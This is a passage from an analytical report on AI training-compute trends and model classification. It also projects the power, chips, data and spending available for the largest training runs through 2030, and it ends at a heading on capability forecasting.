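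The split could explain why two earlier results seemed to conflict. Amodei and Hernandez had found that compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, while Lyzhov had found a doubling time of more than two years from 2018 to 2020. According to Sevilla and colleagues, the first analysis mixed ordinary models with a growing number of very large ones, which steepened the slope, as in the watt-hour example. They acknowledged that a single trend might instead have slowed after 2017, but preferred their own explanation because companies had begun to spend far more on some projects than past trends implied.

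The evidence that large-scale models form a separate class was weak. Sevilla and colleagues first picked these models out by eye. They then set a cut-off of 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of models from about the same time, because it reproduced their selection. Since they defined the class by compute, its members were bound to have more compute than other models, so the gap in level is little evidence that the class is distinct.

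The difference in slope is better evidence, but it depends on few models. From 2016 to 2022, compute doubled every 10.7 months for 19 large-scale models (95 percent interval 7.9 to 25.6 months) and every 5.9 months for 60 regular models (4.4 to 7.9 months). Lower cut-offs expanded the large-scale group to as many as 32 models and gave similar slopes. Sevilla and colleagues said they were "not confident in the distinction" between the two groups.

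A few early models also had a large effect on the estimated trend. The compute of record-setting models doubled about once a year after 2015 if AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are included, but about as fast as it had before 2015 if they are left out. Their compute is also uncertain. Lyzhov's comparison with GPT-3 implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, but Epoch AI's cost table lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, some 300 times less. The lower figure, which may leave out the simulated games that generated the training data, would put AlphaGo Zero well below the start of the large-scale trend line.

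Extending the 2022 trend for large-scale models would have given a poor forecast. The trend line ended at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2022, and its slope implied roughly 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a typical large model by March 2023. GPT-4, released that month, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 14 times as much. The largest model is always above the typical one, but a gap that large after one year suggests that the slope was also too low.

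In its 2024 update, with three times as much data, Epoch AI dropped the large-scale class. It now counts a model as frontier if it is among the ten with the most training compute at its release. The training compute of frontier models grew by a factor of 5.3 a year from 2010 to May 2024, whereas the old definition would have given 3.7 with the same data. The new definition is also less sensitive to the choice of cut-off, since any from the top 5 to the top 20 gives a factor between 5.2 and 5.4. A later Epoch AI analysis likewise found stable slopes for the top 5, 10 and 15.

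The update is closer to the interpretation that Sevilla and colleagues had rejected, in which a single frontier trend slowed. Growth fell to 4.2 times a year after about 2018, or to 3.3 if the sample includes the two AlphaGo models. A top-ten rule still selects models by compute, but it suits a forecaster of large runs and doesn't require treating those runs as a different kind of project.

Epoch AI also checked what growth rates a forecaster could have found in June 2020, just after GPT-3. Training compute had grown 3.2 times a year for notable models of all sizes and 6.9 times a year for frontier models. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP, those rates give 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP by GPT-4's release. GPT-4's actual figure was almost halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. The choice of class changed the forecast about ninefold within three years, though one case can't show that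 averaging the two classes is the best method.

### Growth by domain

Sevilla and colleagues also fitted separate trends for language, vision and games between 2009 and 2022.

| Domain | Models | Doubling time (95 percent interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 36 | 4.8 months (4.1 to 6.2) | 5.7 times |
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 months (5.1 to 7.4) | 4.0 times |
| Games | 13 | 4.5 months (no usable interval) | 6.3 times |
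| All other domains | 19 | 6.8 months (5.8 to 8.2) | 3.4 times |

The data are compatible with equal growth in language and vision models, since the test for a difference in slopes gives a z of only about 1.6. If both estimated rates were exact, language models would gain 32-fold on vision models in ten years. The interval for games includes both rapid growth and decline. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that different games may in effect be different domains.

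The language trend also shows that rapid growth in a class that starts small may not last. Epoch AI found that the compute of notable language models grew 9.5 times a year from June 2017 to May 2024. Much of this growth came from language models catching up with the largest models in other domains. Once they reached the overall frontier around mid-2020, growth among the ten largest slowed to about 5 times a year (90 percent interval 3.1 to 7.3). After five years, a forecast that assumes growth of 9.5 times a year would be 25 times higher than one that assumes 5.

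Vision has a different problem because the class has partly disappeared. Epoch AI's table of 59 models with cost estimates contains seven that handle only vision, and the most recent is from June 2021. From GPT-4 onwards, some entries have several labels, such as language, vision and speech for Grok 4. Small image classifiers still exist, but a forecast of the largest vision models would now mostly cover general models.

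Too few large biology models exist to fit a reliable separate trend. Sevilla and colleagues grouped together all domains with fewer than ten systems, and the cost table contains one biology model, ProtBERT-BFD, at 3.9 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI maintains a separate data set of models trained on biological data, which a forecaster could use to fit a slope and partially pool it with the slopes for other kinds of model.

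Biologists are also using general models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledged using a large language model, nearly as many as acknowledged specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. The acknowledgements don't show what researchers used the models for, and some may have used them only to edit the paper, which is no substitute for predicting a protein's structure. Still, a forecast of AI use in biology that covered only biology models would miss much of that use.

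### Reasoning models: a new class or a break in the trend?

Epoch AI has treated the arrival of reasoning models in both ways. It first fitted one series with a break, using the 17 models that set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between December 2021 and December 2025. The model was

ECI = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

where T is the date of the break, b the slope before it and b + c the slope after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates and got the best fit at 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The break improved the fit by more than enough to justify the extra parameters in about 80 percent of resampled data sets, according to the stricter of two statistical criteria. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Epoch AI didn't compare the break with a smoothly accelerating curve, and Epoch AI has said that real accelerations may be more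 continuous.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to early data, predicted the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated. On three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions, though several accelerating curves did nearly as well. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

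The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI points out that the other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. The speed-up may therefore depend on the type of task as much as on the class of model. But there is only a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

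According to Epoch AI, the slopes in more recent data are 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest. The second figure depends heavily on GPT-4. A line through the ten record-setting non-reasoning models rises by about 6 points a year, but by about 11 without GPT-4, the earliest. GPT-4 did set a record, so there is no good reason to exclude it, but a slope this sensitive to one model is weak evidence that the two classes improve at very different rates.

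The date of the break doesn't quite fit the arrival of reasoning models either. OpenAI released the first ones on 12 September 2024, but the 90 percent interval for the break ends on 19 August. This may be partly because the two halves of the fitted line have to meet, so a jump in capability in September would make the line start climbing earlier. Ordinary models were also improving faster from early 2024, before any reasoning model came out.

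The boundary between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also blurred in other ways. Around the same time, developers increased reinforcement learning, let models use more compute per answer and trained them to write out their reasoning. In July 2025, Alibaba released Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-235B. The Thinking version scored 144.8 on the ECI. The Instruct version, which answers without extended reasoning, scored 139.0, still above GPT-4.5, the last model that Epoch AI lists as setting a record among non-reasoning models.

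The choice hardly affects a forecast of the best score. Growth after the break was 15.5 points a year and growth of the reasoning class is 14, so after two years the forecasts differ by only 3 points. The choice matters more for interpretation. Ho and colleagues propose watching such series for a sudden acceleration caused by AI automating its own research. A new training method could produce a similar acceleration, so a forecaster who saw one would need other evidence of the cause.

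### Why GPT-5 fell below the compute trend

Each flagship GPT model used to need far more compute than the one before. GPT-3 took about 160 times as much as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as GPT-4, though the estimate could be off by a factor of three either way.

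Extrapolating from GPT-4 at the flagship series' growth rate of 10.9 times a year would have given a figure about 100 times too high. The partially pooled rate of 5.3 times a year would still have given one 17 times too high. No weighting of past models could have accounted for a change in how OpenAI trained the next one.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the drop in compute by separating two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and, in recent models, to reason. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. With new reasoning methods, a developer could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training by doing more post-training.

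In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training gives the same performance as spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with the new methods. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and training data. Epoch AI thinks that competition led OpenAI to post-train a smaller model as far as it could and release that instead. This explanation is plausible, but Epoch AI inferred it from outside the company, using estimated costs.

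The saving was also likely to be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million in the illustration would grow to $200 million in eight months, matching the cost of the original pre-training. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, already used between 10 and 100 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. It therefore expected training compute to return to its earlier growth, although a lack of good data or training tasks might prevent this.

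The most compute-intensive models, meanwhile, stayed on trend. Growth of 4.2 times a year from GPT-4 would give 5.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶. Most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied the compute of the largest run by 56 over that period. Forecasts for the most capable models and for the largest ones therefore need separate trends.

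### What a split gains and what it loses

The case for forecasting classes of model separately is clearest when they face different limits. A large training run needs a great deal of power at one site or a few linked ones, while a company can spread its inference over many sites. Long conversations need fast memory, which is why the world's capacity to run agents grew faster than its FLOP/s. Newer chips have also reduced energy use much more for text than for video. A pooled trend can't show these differences, including when one use is close to its limit while another has room to grow.

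People also use the classes of model for different reasons. Demand for video models may follow advertising and entertainment, and demand for coding agents may follow software budgets. If those markets grow at different rates, past growth in total use is weak evidence about the future mix.

Yet the classes draw on the same chips and electricity. Epoch AI found from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and a company can move some of that capacity to customers when demand rises. Separate forecasts ignore this competition and can add up to more chips and electricity than exist. Suppose training uses 4 gigawatts and grows by a factor of 2.2 each year, while inference uses 6 gigawatts and grows by a factor of 3. After three years they would together need about 205 gigawatts. If supply doubled each year from 10 gigawatts, only 80 would be available.

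A forecaster who splits the total should therefore also forecast the supply and decide which use would be cut if supply falls short. The forecast errors are also correlated, because a chip shortage would reduce every class at once. Treating the errors as independent would make the range for the total too narrow.

Drawing class boundaries after seeing the data also risks creating false classes, since almost any scattered set of points contains a group that seems to follow its own line. Choosing the classes in advance and testing them on later models reduces this risk. When the evidence is unclear, partial pooling is usually safer than fitting a separate slope, but it doesn't help if the boundary between classes later disappears.

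### Which classes to use for each purpose

A forecast of training power should use one series of the largest runs, ranked by compute, whatever the models do, because a megawatt puts the same load on the grid whether the model writes text or plays Go. Pre-training and reinforcement learning are worth separating only if there are data on how much compute each uses and how much of the chips' capacity each achieves.

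Forecasters should split the electricity used to run AI models by type of request, at least into short answers, reasoning answers, agents, images and video. They should forecast the number of requests and the average energy per request for each type, then check the total against the chips and power available.

Forecasts of **user cost** should have a separate series for each task and required quality, and each series should include every model that can do the task to that standard. A buyer can choose between a large model that answers at once and a small one that reasons for longer, so the relevant price is the lower of the two. Separate series for each architecture would not show when one replaces another.

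**Capability.** We recommend forecasting the best score from any class of model as one series, with the faster growth since 2024 as the starting point and a slower rate as an alternative. If there are enough results for both, we also recommend separate forecasts for tasks whose answers computers can check and tasks whose answers they can't. Non-reasoning models need their own series only where speed or cost rules out long answers.

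## Projecting compute, power and spending to 2030

A forecaster can project AI's inputs in three ways. The first is to assume that recent growth will continue, which works well for a year or two because companies have already ordered much of the equipment they will use in that time. The second is to project the factors behind that growth separately. This takes more data, but it lets the forecaster change one factor, such as the length of training runs, when there is a reason to expect a change. The third is to estimate the power, chips, data and money that could be available by the target date. This gives an upper limit rather than an expected value, and it matters most over five years or more, when exponential growth can exceed what anyone could supply.

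### The largest training run in 2030

EPRI and Epoch AI used the first two methods to forecast that the largest training run will need 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030, up from about 100 megawatts in early 2025. Extending the past trend in peak power gives growth of 2.2 times a year. For the other method, they combined these assumptions:

- Training compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year (3.6 to 4.9).
- Hardware does 1.33 to 1.52 times as much work per joule each year. The higher figure assumes that developers switch to 8-bit training within five years and that this doubles efficiency.
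- Training runs get 10 to 20 percent longer each year.

Random draws from these ranges gave a central estimate of 2.6x growth per year, with a 10th percentile of 2.2x and a 90th percentile of 2.9x.

The central rate is above the historical one mainly because EPRI expects training runs to lengthen more slowly than they have in the past. With efficiency growing by a factor of 1.42 a year (the middle of the range) and duration by 1.15, power grows by a factor of 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or 2.6 a year. If duration kept growing by 50 percent a year, as it has for the largest models since 2018, power would grow by a factor of only 2.0. But a 100-day run would then become a 760-day run in five years, which is longer than developers want to wait for a model.

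| Growth in power per year | Growth over five years | Starting from 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 52 times | 5 GW |
| 2.6 times | 119 times | 12 GW |
| 2.9 times | 205 times | 21 GW |

The highest result is four times the lowest, although the yearly growth rates differ by less than a third. EPRI's range of 4 to 16 gigawatts corresponds to slightly less than five years of growth. An error in the starting point matters less, since starting from 150 megawatts would raise every result by half.

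The high end assumes developers will respond to the limit on duration by building bigger clusters rather than letting compute grow more slowly. EPRI says the higher growth rates are less likely to be achievable.

### What supply would allow

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, which would lead to training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. It estimated four limits separately and concluded that runs of this size would probably be feasible. Power would limit growth first, followed by chips.

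| Limit | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 million to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Set by delays within the cluster | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

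Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which needed about 27 megawatts. The larger run uses 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again and runs to last three times as long. Power therefore grows by 5,000 ÷ 24, or about 200 times, to roughly 6 gigawatts.

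To estimate the supply, Epoch AI assumed that American data-centre capacity would grow by 15 percent a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of that and put 80 percent of its share into one run, which comes to 8 gigawatts.

This calculation is fragile because it finds the power available for AI by subtracting one large number from another. If total capacity grew by 10 percent a year, only about 11 gigawatts would be left for AI, while growth of 20 percent would leave nearly 60. The assumption that one run uses 80 percent of a company's share also looks high, given that companies' largest clusters have typically had about ten times the performance that the largest known runs required. At 20 percent, a run would get 2 gigawatts.

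**Chips.** A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that one developer could get about a fifth of world production, so production would have to reach around 100 million. It expected the bottlenecks to be high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into a finished chip. Both looked able to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year.

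**Data.** Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, and that images and video might add the equivalent of 400 trillion. It assumed that developers would train on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. Since training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens.

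A ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter may be too low for mixture-of-experts models. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that a model using one in 32 of its experts might do best when trained on 240 tokens per active parameter. The same stock of data would then support training runs a twelfth as large, and the bottom of Epoch AI's range would fall from 6 × 10²⁸ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers can repeat data or generate more with existing models. Epoch AI left generated data out of its estimate, and calculated that producing enough of it might double the compute a model needs.

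**Latency.** A model learns from its data in batches, and each batch has to wait for the results of the one before. Larger models take longer per batch, and beyond a certain size, larger batches bring little benefit. This limits how many batches a developer can complete in nine months, however many chips it has. The limit is far above the others. Even data centres linked by an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre could synchronise in about a tenth of a second, which leaves time for 240 million updates in 300 days.

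### The limits in late 2026

The largest sites have kept roughly to the required pace. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. If training runs also lengthen by 15 percent a year, training compute could grow about 3.8-fold a year. The record for power at a single site has grown more slowly, about 2.3-fold a year, close to the bottom of EPRI's range.

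Chip production is ahead of what the 2024 analysis required. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. About 13 million of these were therefore sold in 2025, and annual production would have to grow only 1.5-fold a year to reach 100 million in 2030. However, the predicted bottlenecks in packaging and high-bandwidth memory did limit the output of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the supply of processors did not.

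The evidence on construction is mixed. 10/12 Industry Report's *Is America's data center boom slowing down?* reports figures from the property company CBRE showing that American data-centre capacity under construction fell from 6.35 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 5.99 a year later. Developers blamed delays in permits, zoning and power supply. Vacancy in the main markets was at a record low of 1.4 percent, so weak demand can't explain the fall. OpenAI's plans alone exceed CBRE's count, so the count probably misses some sites that technology companies build for themselves.

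Announcements exaggerate how much data-centre capacity is coming. SemiAnalysis warns that a data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, and that some developers announce gigawatt sites before ordering the equipment with the longest waiting times. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Both can be true if experienced builders with secured power are much faster than others, so a forecaster should base estimates on construction progress rather than press releases.

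Spending plans still point to rapid growth. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier, and expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025.

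Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a cluster for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If it cost $300 billion and lost a quarter of that value each year, hardware depreciation alone would be $75 billion a year, 1.5 times OpenAI's entire compute budget for 2026.

Companies spending this much have so far found the money. Epoch AI concluded in a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep increasing it.

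World investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70 percent a year. Four more years of growth at that rate would raise world investment to $8 trillion a year, which seems out of reach unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

Individual developers can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20 percent and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and more than 80 percent after five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's total. Forecasters who extend one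 company's growth to 2030 should check what share of the world's chips that growth implies.

### Longer lead times

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in September 2025, argues that compute growth will slow before any physical limit constrains it. Investors don't know how much a larger system will earn, so they prefer to invest in stages and see the results of each before paying for the next. Larger stages take longer to complete.

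| What a developer has to arrange | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

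OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing by 2.2 times a year. At that rate, its stock would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until about 2035. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times.

The length of the delay is much less certain than its existence. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would move the date only to about 2032. Epoch AI lets the delays accumulate but gives no formula. The article also treats eight months per tenfold increase as its central figure in one passage, and says four months is plausible.

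Lead times can also shrink. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have all the money. Even if a company's total compute grows more slowly, Epoch AI thinks its training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because the company can move chips to training from other work.

OpenAI's plans for 2026 and 2027 show no slowdown so far. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because the plans involve tens of billions of dollars a year and the longest lead times apply to spending in the hundreds of billions.

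### Why electricity can be the limit

Cottier and colleagues estimate that electricity makes up only 2 to 6 percent of the cost of developing a frontier model. Electricity could still delay development, because developers can easily afford more of it but can't always get it delivered in time.

Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the building's power. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs 12 cents an hour. If there are no other running costs, an owner who has already bought the chip would rather pay up to about 17 times that price than leave it idle. High electricity prices therefore do little to reduce demand.

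New power plants are affordable too. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that paying for new gas plants and their fuel would raise AI developers' hardware costs by about 20 percent, or perhaps 40 percent by 2030. Gas and solar plants can take less than two years to build, but new transmission lines typically take about ten. Power plants waited an average of five years for permission to connect to the American grid, and a transformer could take two years to arrive. EPRI similarly says that the grid can support data centre growth but that timing is a major challenge.

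Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site. Others link data centres in different places, so that each grid supplies only part of the total. Both approaches still require generating capacity, but they can bring it into use sooner. Forecasters should therefore model how much power will be available by a given date, as well as its price.

### Total electricity from the top down

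The top-down method starts with the electricity used by all data centres and assigns part of it to AI. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites the International Energy Agency (IEA), which estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024 and projected about 945 in 2030. Their use would grow by 15 percent a year, and their share of the world's electricity would rise from 1.5 percent to roughly 3 percent.

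EPRI reports that the IEA put AI's share of data-centre electricity use at 15 percent in 2024, or about 62 terawatt-hours, and thought that demand from data centres designed for AI could quadruple by 2030. That would bring demand to about 250 terawatt-hours.

Chen and colleagues project that the data centres of six large technology companies will use between 239 and 295 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 118 in 2024. The range comes largely from assumed expansion rates of 15, 25 and 35 percent, so it is little evidence for any of those rates. The regional results may be more useful. Chen and colleagues expect data centres' demand in Ireland to approach half of local generation, compared with less than a tenth in Texas, even though they expect Texas to be one of the largest users.

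EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) built low, medium and high scenarios for the United States from records of data centre capacity that is operating, under construction or announced. Data centres now use 4 to 5 percent of American electricity, and in these scenarios they would use 9 to 17 percent in 2030. These projections are about 60 percent higher than those EPRI made in 2024. In the same scenarios, Virginia's data centres would use 39 to 57 percent of the state's electricity.

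### Total electricity from the bottom up

The bottom-up method multiplies the number of chips in operation by the power each needs, including servers and cooling. Epoch AI's figures give an estimate of worldwide capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts supported about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1,100 watts each. This is less than the 1,500 watts a real H100 needs because newer chips do more work per watt. If chips take three months to install, the equivalent of 16 million H100s were in operation worldwide, with a total capacity of about 18 gigawatts.

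Capacity is the most power the sites can draw. If they draw 70 percent of it on average, 18 gigawatts comes to 110 terawatt-hours a year, nearly twice the IEA's figure for AI in 2024. The main uncertainty is the watts per H100-equivalent, because other owners may have older chips than OpenAI.

EPRI took a slightly earlier starting point, 10 gigawatts worldwide in 2025, and projected it in several ways.

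| Basis | Assumed growth per year | World AI capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Power needs of installed Nvidia chips | 64 percent | 120 GW |
| Rapid expansion of chip production | 70 percent | 140 GW |
| Investment keeps growing at its 2025 rate | 40 percent | 100 GW |
| Bloomberg Intelligence's investment forecast | 5 percent | 60 GW |

The table's third row may be too low. EPRI says it added 14 gigawatts in 2025 and 40 percent more each year after that through 2029, which gives about 160 gigawatts before subtracting retired chips.

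At 70 percent average use, 120 gigawatts would consume about 740 terawatt-hours a year, three times the 250 implied by the IEA's figures for AI. The IEA's estimate now looks low. Starting from 110 terawatt-hours at the end of 2025, consumption would need to grow by only 23 percent a year to reach 250 four years later, and investment has been growing three times as fast. The bottom-up projections may be too high, since most of them assume that exceptional growth in spending will last until 2030.

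Converting a spending forecast into a power forecast adds more uncertainty. EPRI assumes that chips improve at similar rates per watt and per dollar, so the power needed for each dollar of chips stays constant. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI expected chips to improve faster per dollar than per watt, which would double the power needed per dollar by 2030.

### Training, experiments and inference

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, research experiments and inference took roughly equal amounts of power, but the split varies widely between companies. Google reported in 2022 that inference had used 60 percent of its machine-learning energy over three years. Facebook reported the same year that 70 percent of its AI power capacity went to inference, 20 percent to training and 10 percent to experiments.

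The split also depends on growth. Suppose that a company always spends as much compute running a model as it spent training it, and that each model takes g times as much training compute as the last. While the company trains a new model and serves the previous one,

training's share = g ÷ (1 + g)

With g = 4, training takes 80 percent of compute, and Epoch AI's assumption for the largest run comes from this figure. If growth slows to 1.5 times, the share falls to 60 percent. A slowdown in training would therefore shift compute towards inference even if customers' habits didn't change. This matters for the grid because companies can move some inference to places with spare power.

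Many people expect total electricity use to fall as each answer takes less energy. But the total also depends on the number of answers:

growth in total energy = growth in answers ÷ growth in answers per kilowatt-hour

If efficiency improves fivefold and people request ten times as many answers, energy use doubles. Efficiency also raises demand, because cheaper answers make new uses worthwhile. Total energy use falls only if demand grows by less than efficiency does.

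More efficient training has not stopped AI investment from growing. DeepSeek's V3 matched Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the compute, and some observers expected spending to fall. EPRI notes that after DeepSeek released its next model, every large American cloud company announced substantial increases in AI investment for 2025. Where electricity supply is the main constraint, efficiency gains let operators produce more with the same supply, so total use stays at the limit.

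### Token supply and demand

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world could produce if all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. These chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing performance. Epoch AI calculated the time needed for arithmetic and for moving data through memory, and assumed that the slower of the two determined the total time. It then adjusted this calculation to match 111 real tests, in which chips achieved about 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their memory speed.

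To measure demand, Epoch AI used an outside estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. That number appears to include input tokens, which make up most of the total. The last column shows the equivalent number of output tokens for each type of request.

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Possible supply, output tokens per second | Demand, output tokens per second |
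|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 560 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 190 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 40 million |

On these figures, supply exceeds demand 13-fold even for the longest requests. Epoch AI finds a much smaller gap because it compares the full, unconverted 5 billion with the supply of output tokens, although it does convert a similar figure for Google.

However, demand, measured in tokens, has grown about tenfold a year while supply has grown by a factor of 3.4 a year, so the margin shrinks by a factor of 2.9 each year. At that rate, a 13-fold margin would last about two and a half years and a 36-fold margin a little over three.

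Epoch AI reached an earlier date for a shortage by considering programmers' use of AI. If all programmers who use AI daily used as much as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. For requests with 128,000 input tokens, the upper figure is eight times the supply. That figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes that every one of these programmers spends the full $300 a day that some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed.

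Even so, there were signs of scarcity in 2026. Rental prices for AI chips rose by around 30 percent, and Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at busy times. The calculation could fail to show such a shortage because companies also need the chips for training, and because the most popular models may be larger than Kimi K2.6. Scarcity could also be uneven, with high prices for the best models while most users move to smaller ones.

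### How earlier compute forecasts fared

In OpenAI's 2018 post *AI and Compute*, Amodei and Hernandez reported that compute was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser warned in 2022 that this trend could not last, and the projected costs support them. Had the trend continued while each dollar bought 30 percent more compute every year, costs would have risen almost ninefold a year, and the successor to a $1 million run in 2018 would have cost about $4 trillion in 2025.

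Growth in compute for the largest models slowed from 6.7 times a year before 2018 to 4.2 times a year since, according to EPRI. Extending OpenAI's trend from 2018 to 2025 would have overestimated compute about 1,200-fold. Better data would have greatly reduced the error, but extending even EPRI's pre-2018 rate would have overestimated compute 26-fold.

Lohn and Musser were therefore right that the trend could not continue, and by later estimates it had already ended when they wrote. But we can't work out the next growth rate just by showing that the current one is unsustainable. Anyone who concluded in early 2022 that compute had nearly stopped growing would have missed a further 150-fold increase by mid-2025.

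Supply-based forecasts can also be too cautious. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis implied that AI data centres in the United States would have about 6.5 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If the country had half of the 18 gigawatts estimated above, the actual figure was 9 gigawatts. Epoch AI based its projection on utilities' plans, which had not caught up with demand.

### A worked projection

One way to combine the methods is to extend the trend for as long as companies' plans support it, then switch to a slower rate that supply could sustain. The example starts with Grok 4 in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 150 megawatts and $500 million. In one case, compute grows fourfold a year until January 2030. In the other, growth slows to twofold a year from January 2028, a rate invented to represent a period when developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips. Both cases assume that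 energy efficiency grows by a factor of 1.42 a year, training duration by 1.15 and compute per dollar by 1.49.

| In January 2030 | Fourfold growth throughout | Slower growth from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 6.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Power | 8.4 GW | 2.1 GW |
| Amortised cost of the run | $43 billion | $11 billion |

Two years of slower growth reduce every result by a factor of four. The faster case reaches the scale that Epoch AI considered feasible in 2024, but it needs more power than Epoch AI expected at any single site. The slower case falls below EPRI's range and would fit within one large campus.

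## Turning a compute path into a capability forecast

Forecasting capability from projected compute requires a measure of capability and a rule that relates that measure to compute. The choice of measure matters because the same progress can look like a slowdown on one and like exponential growth on another.

### Benchmark scores, the ECI and time horizons

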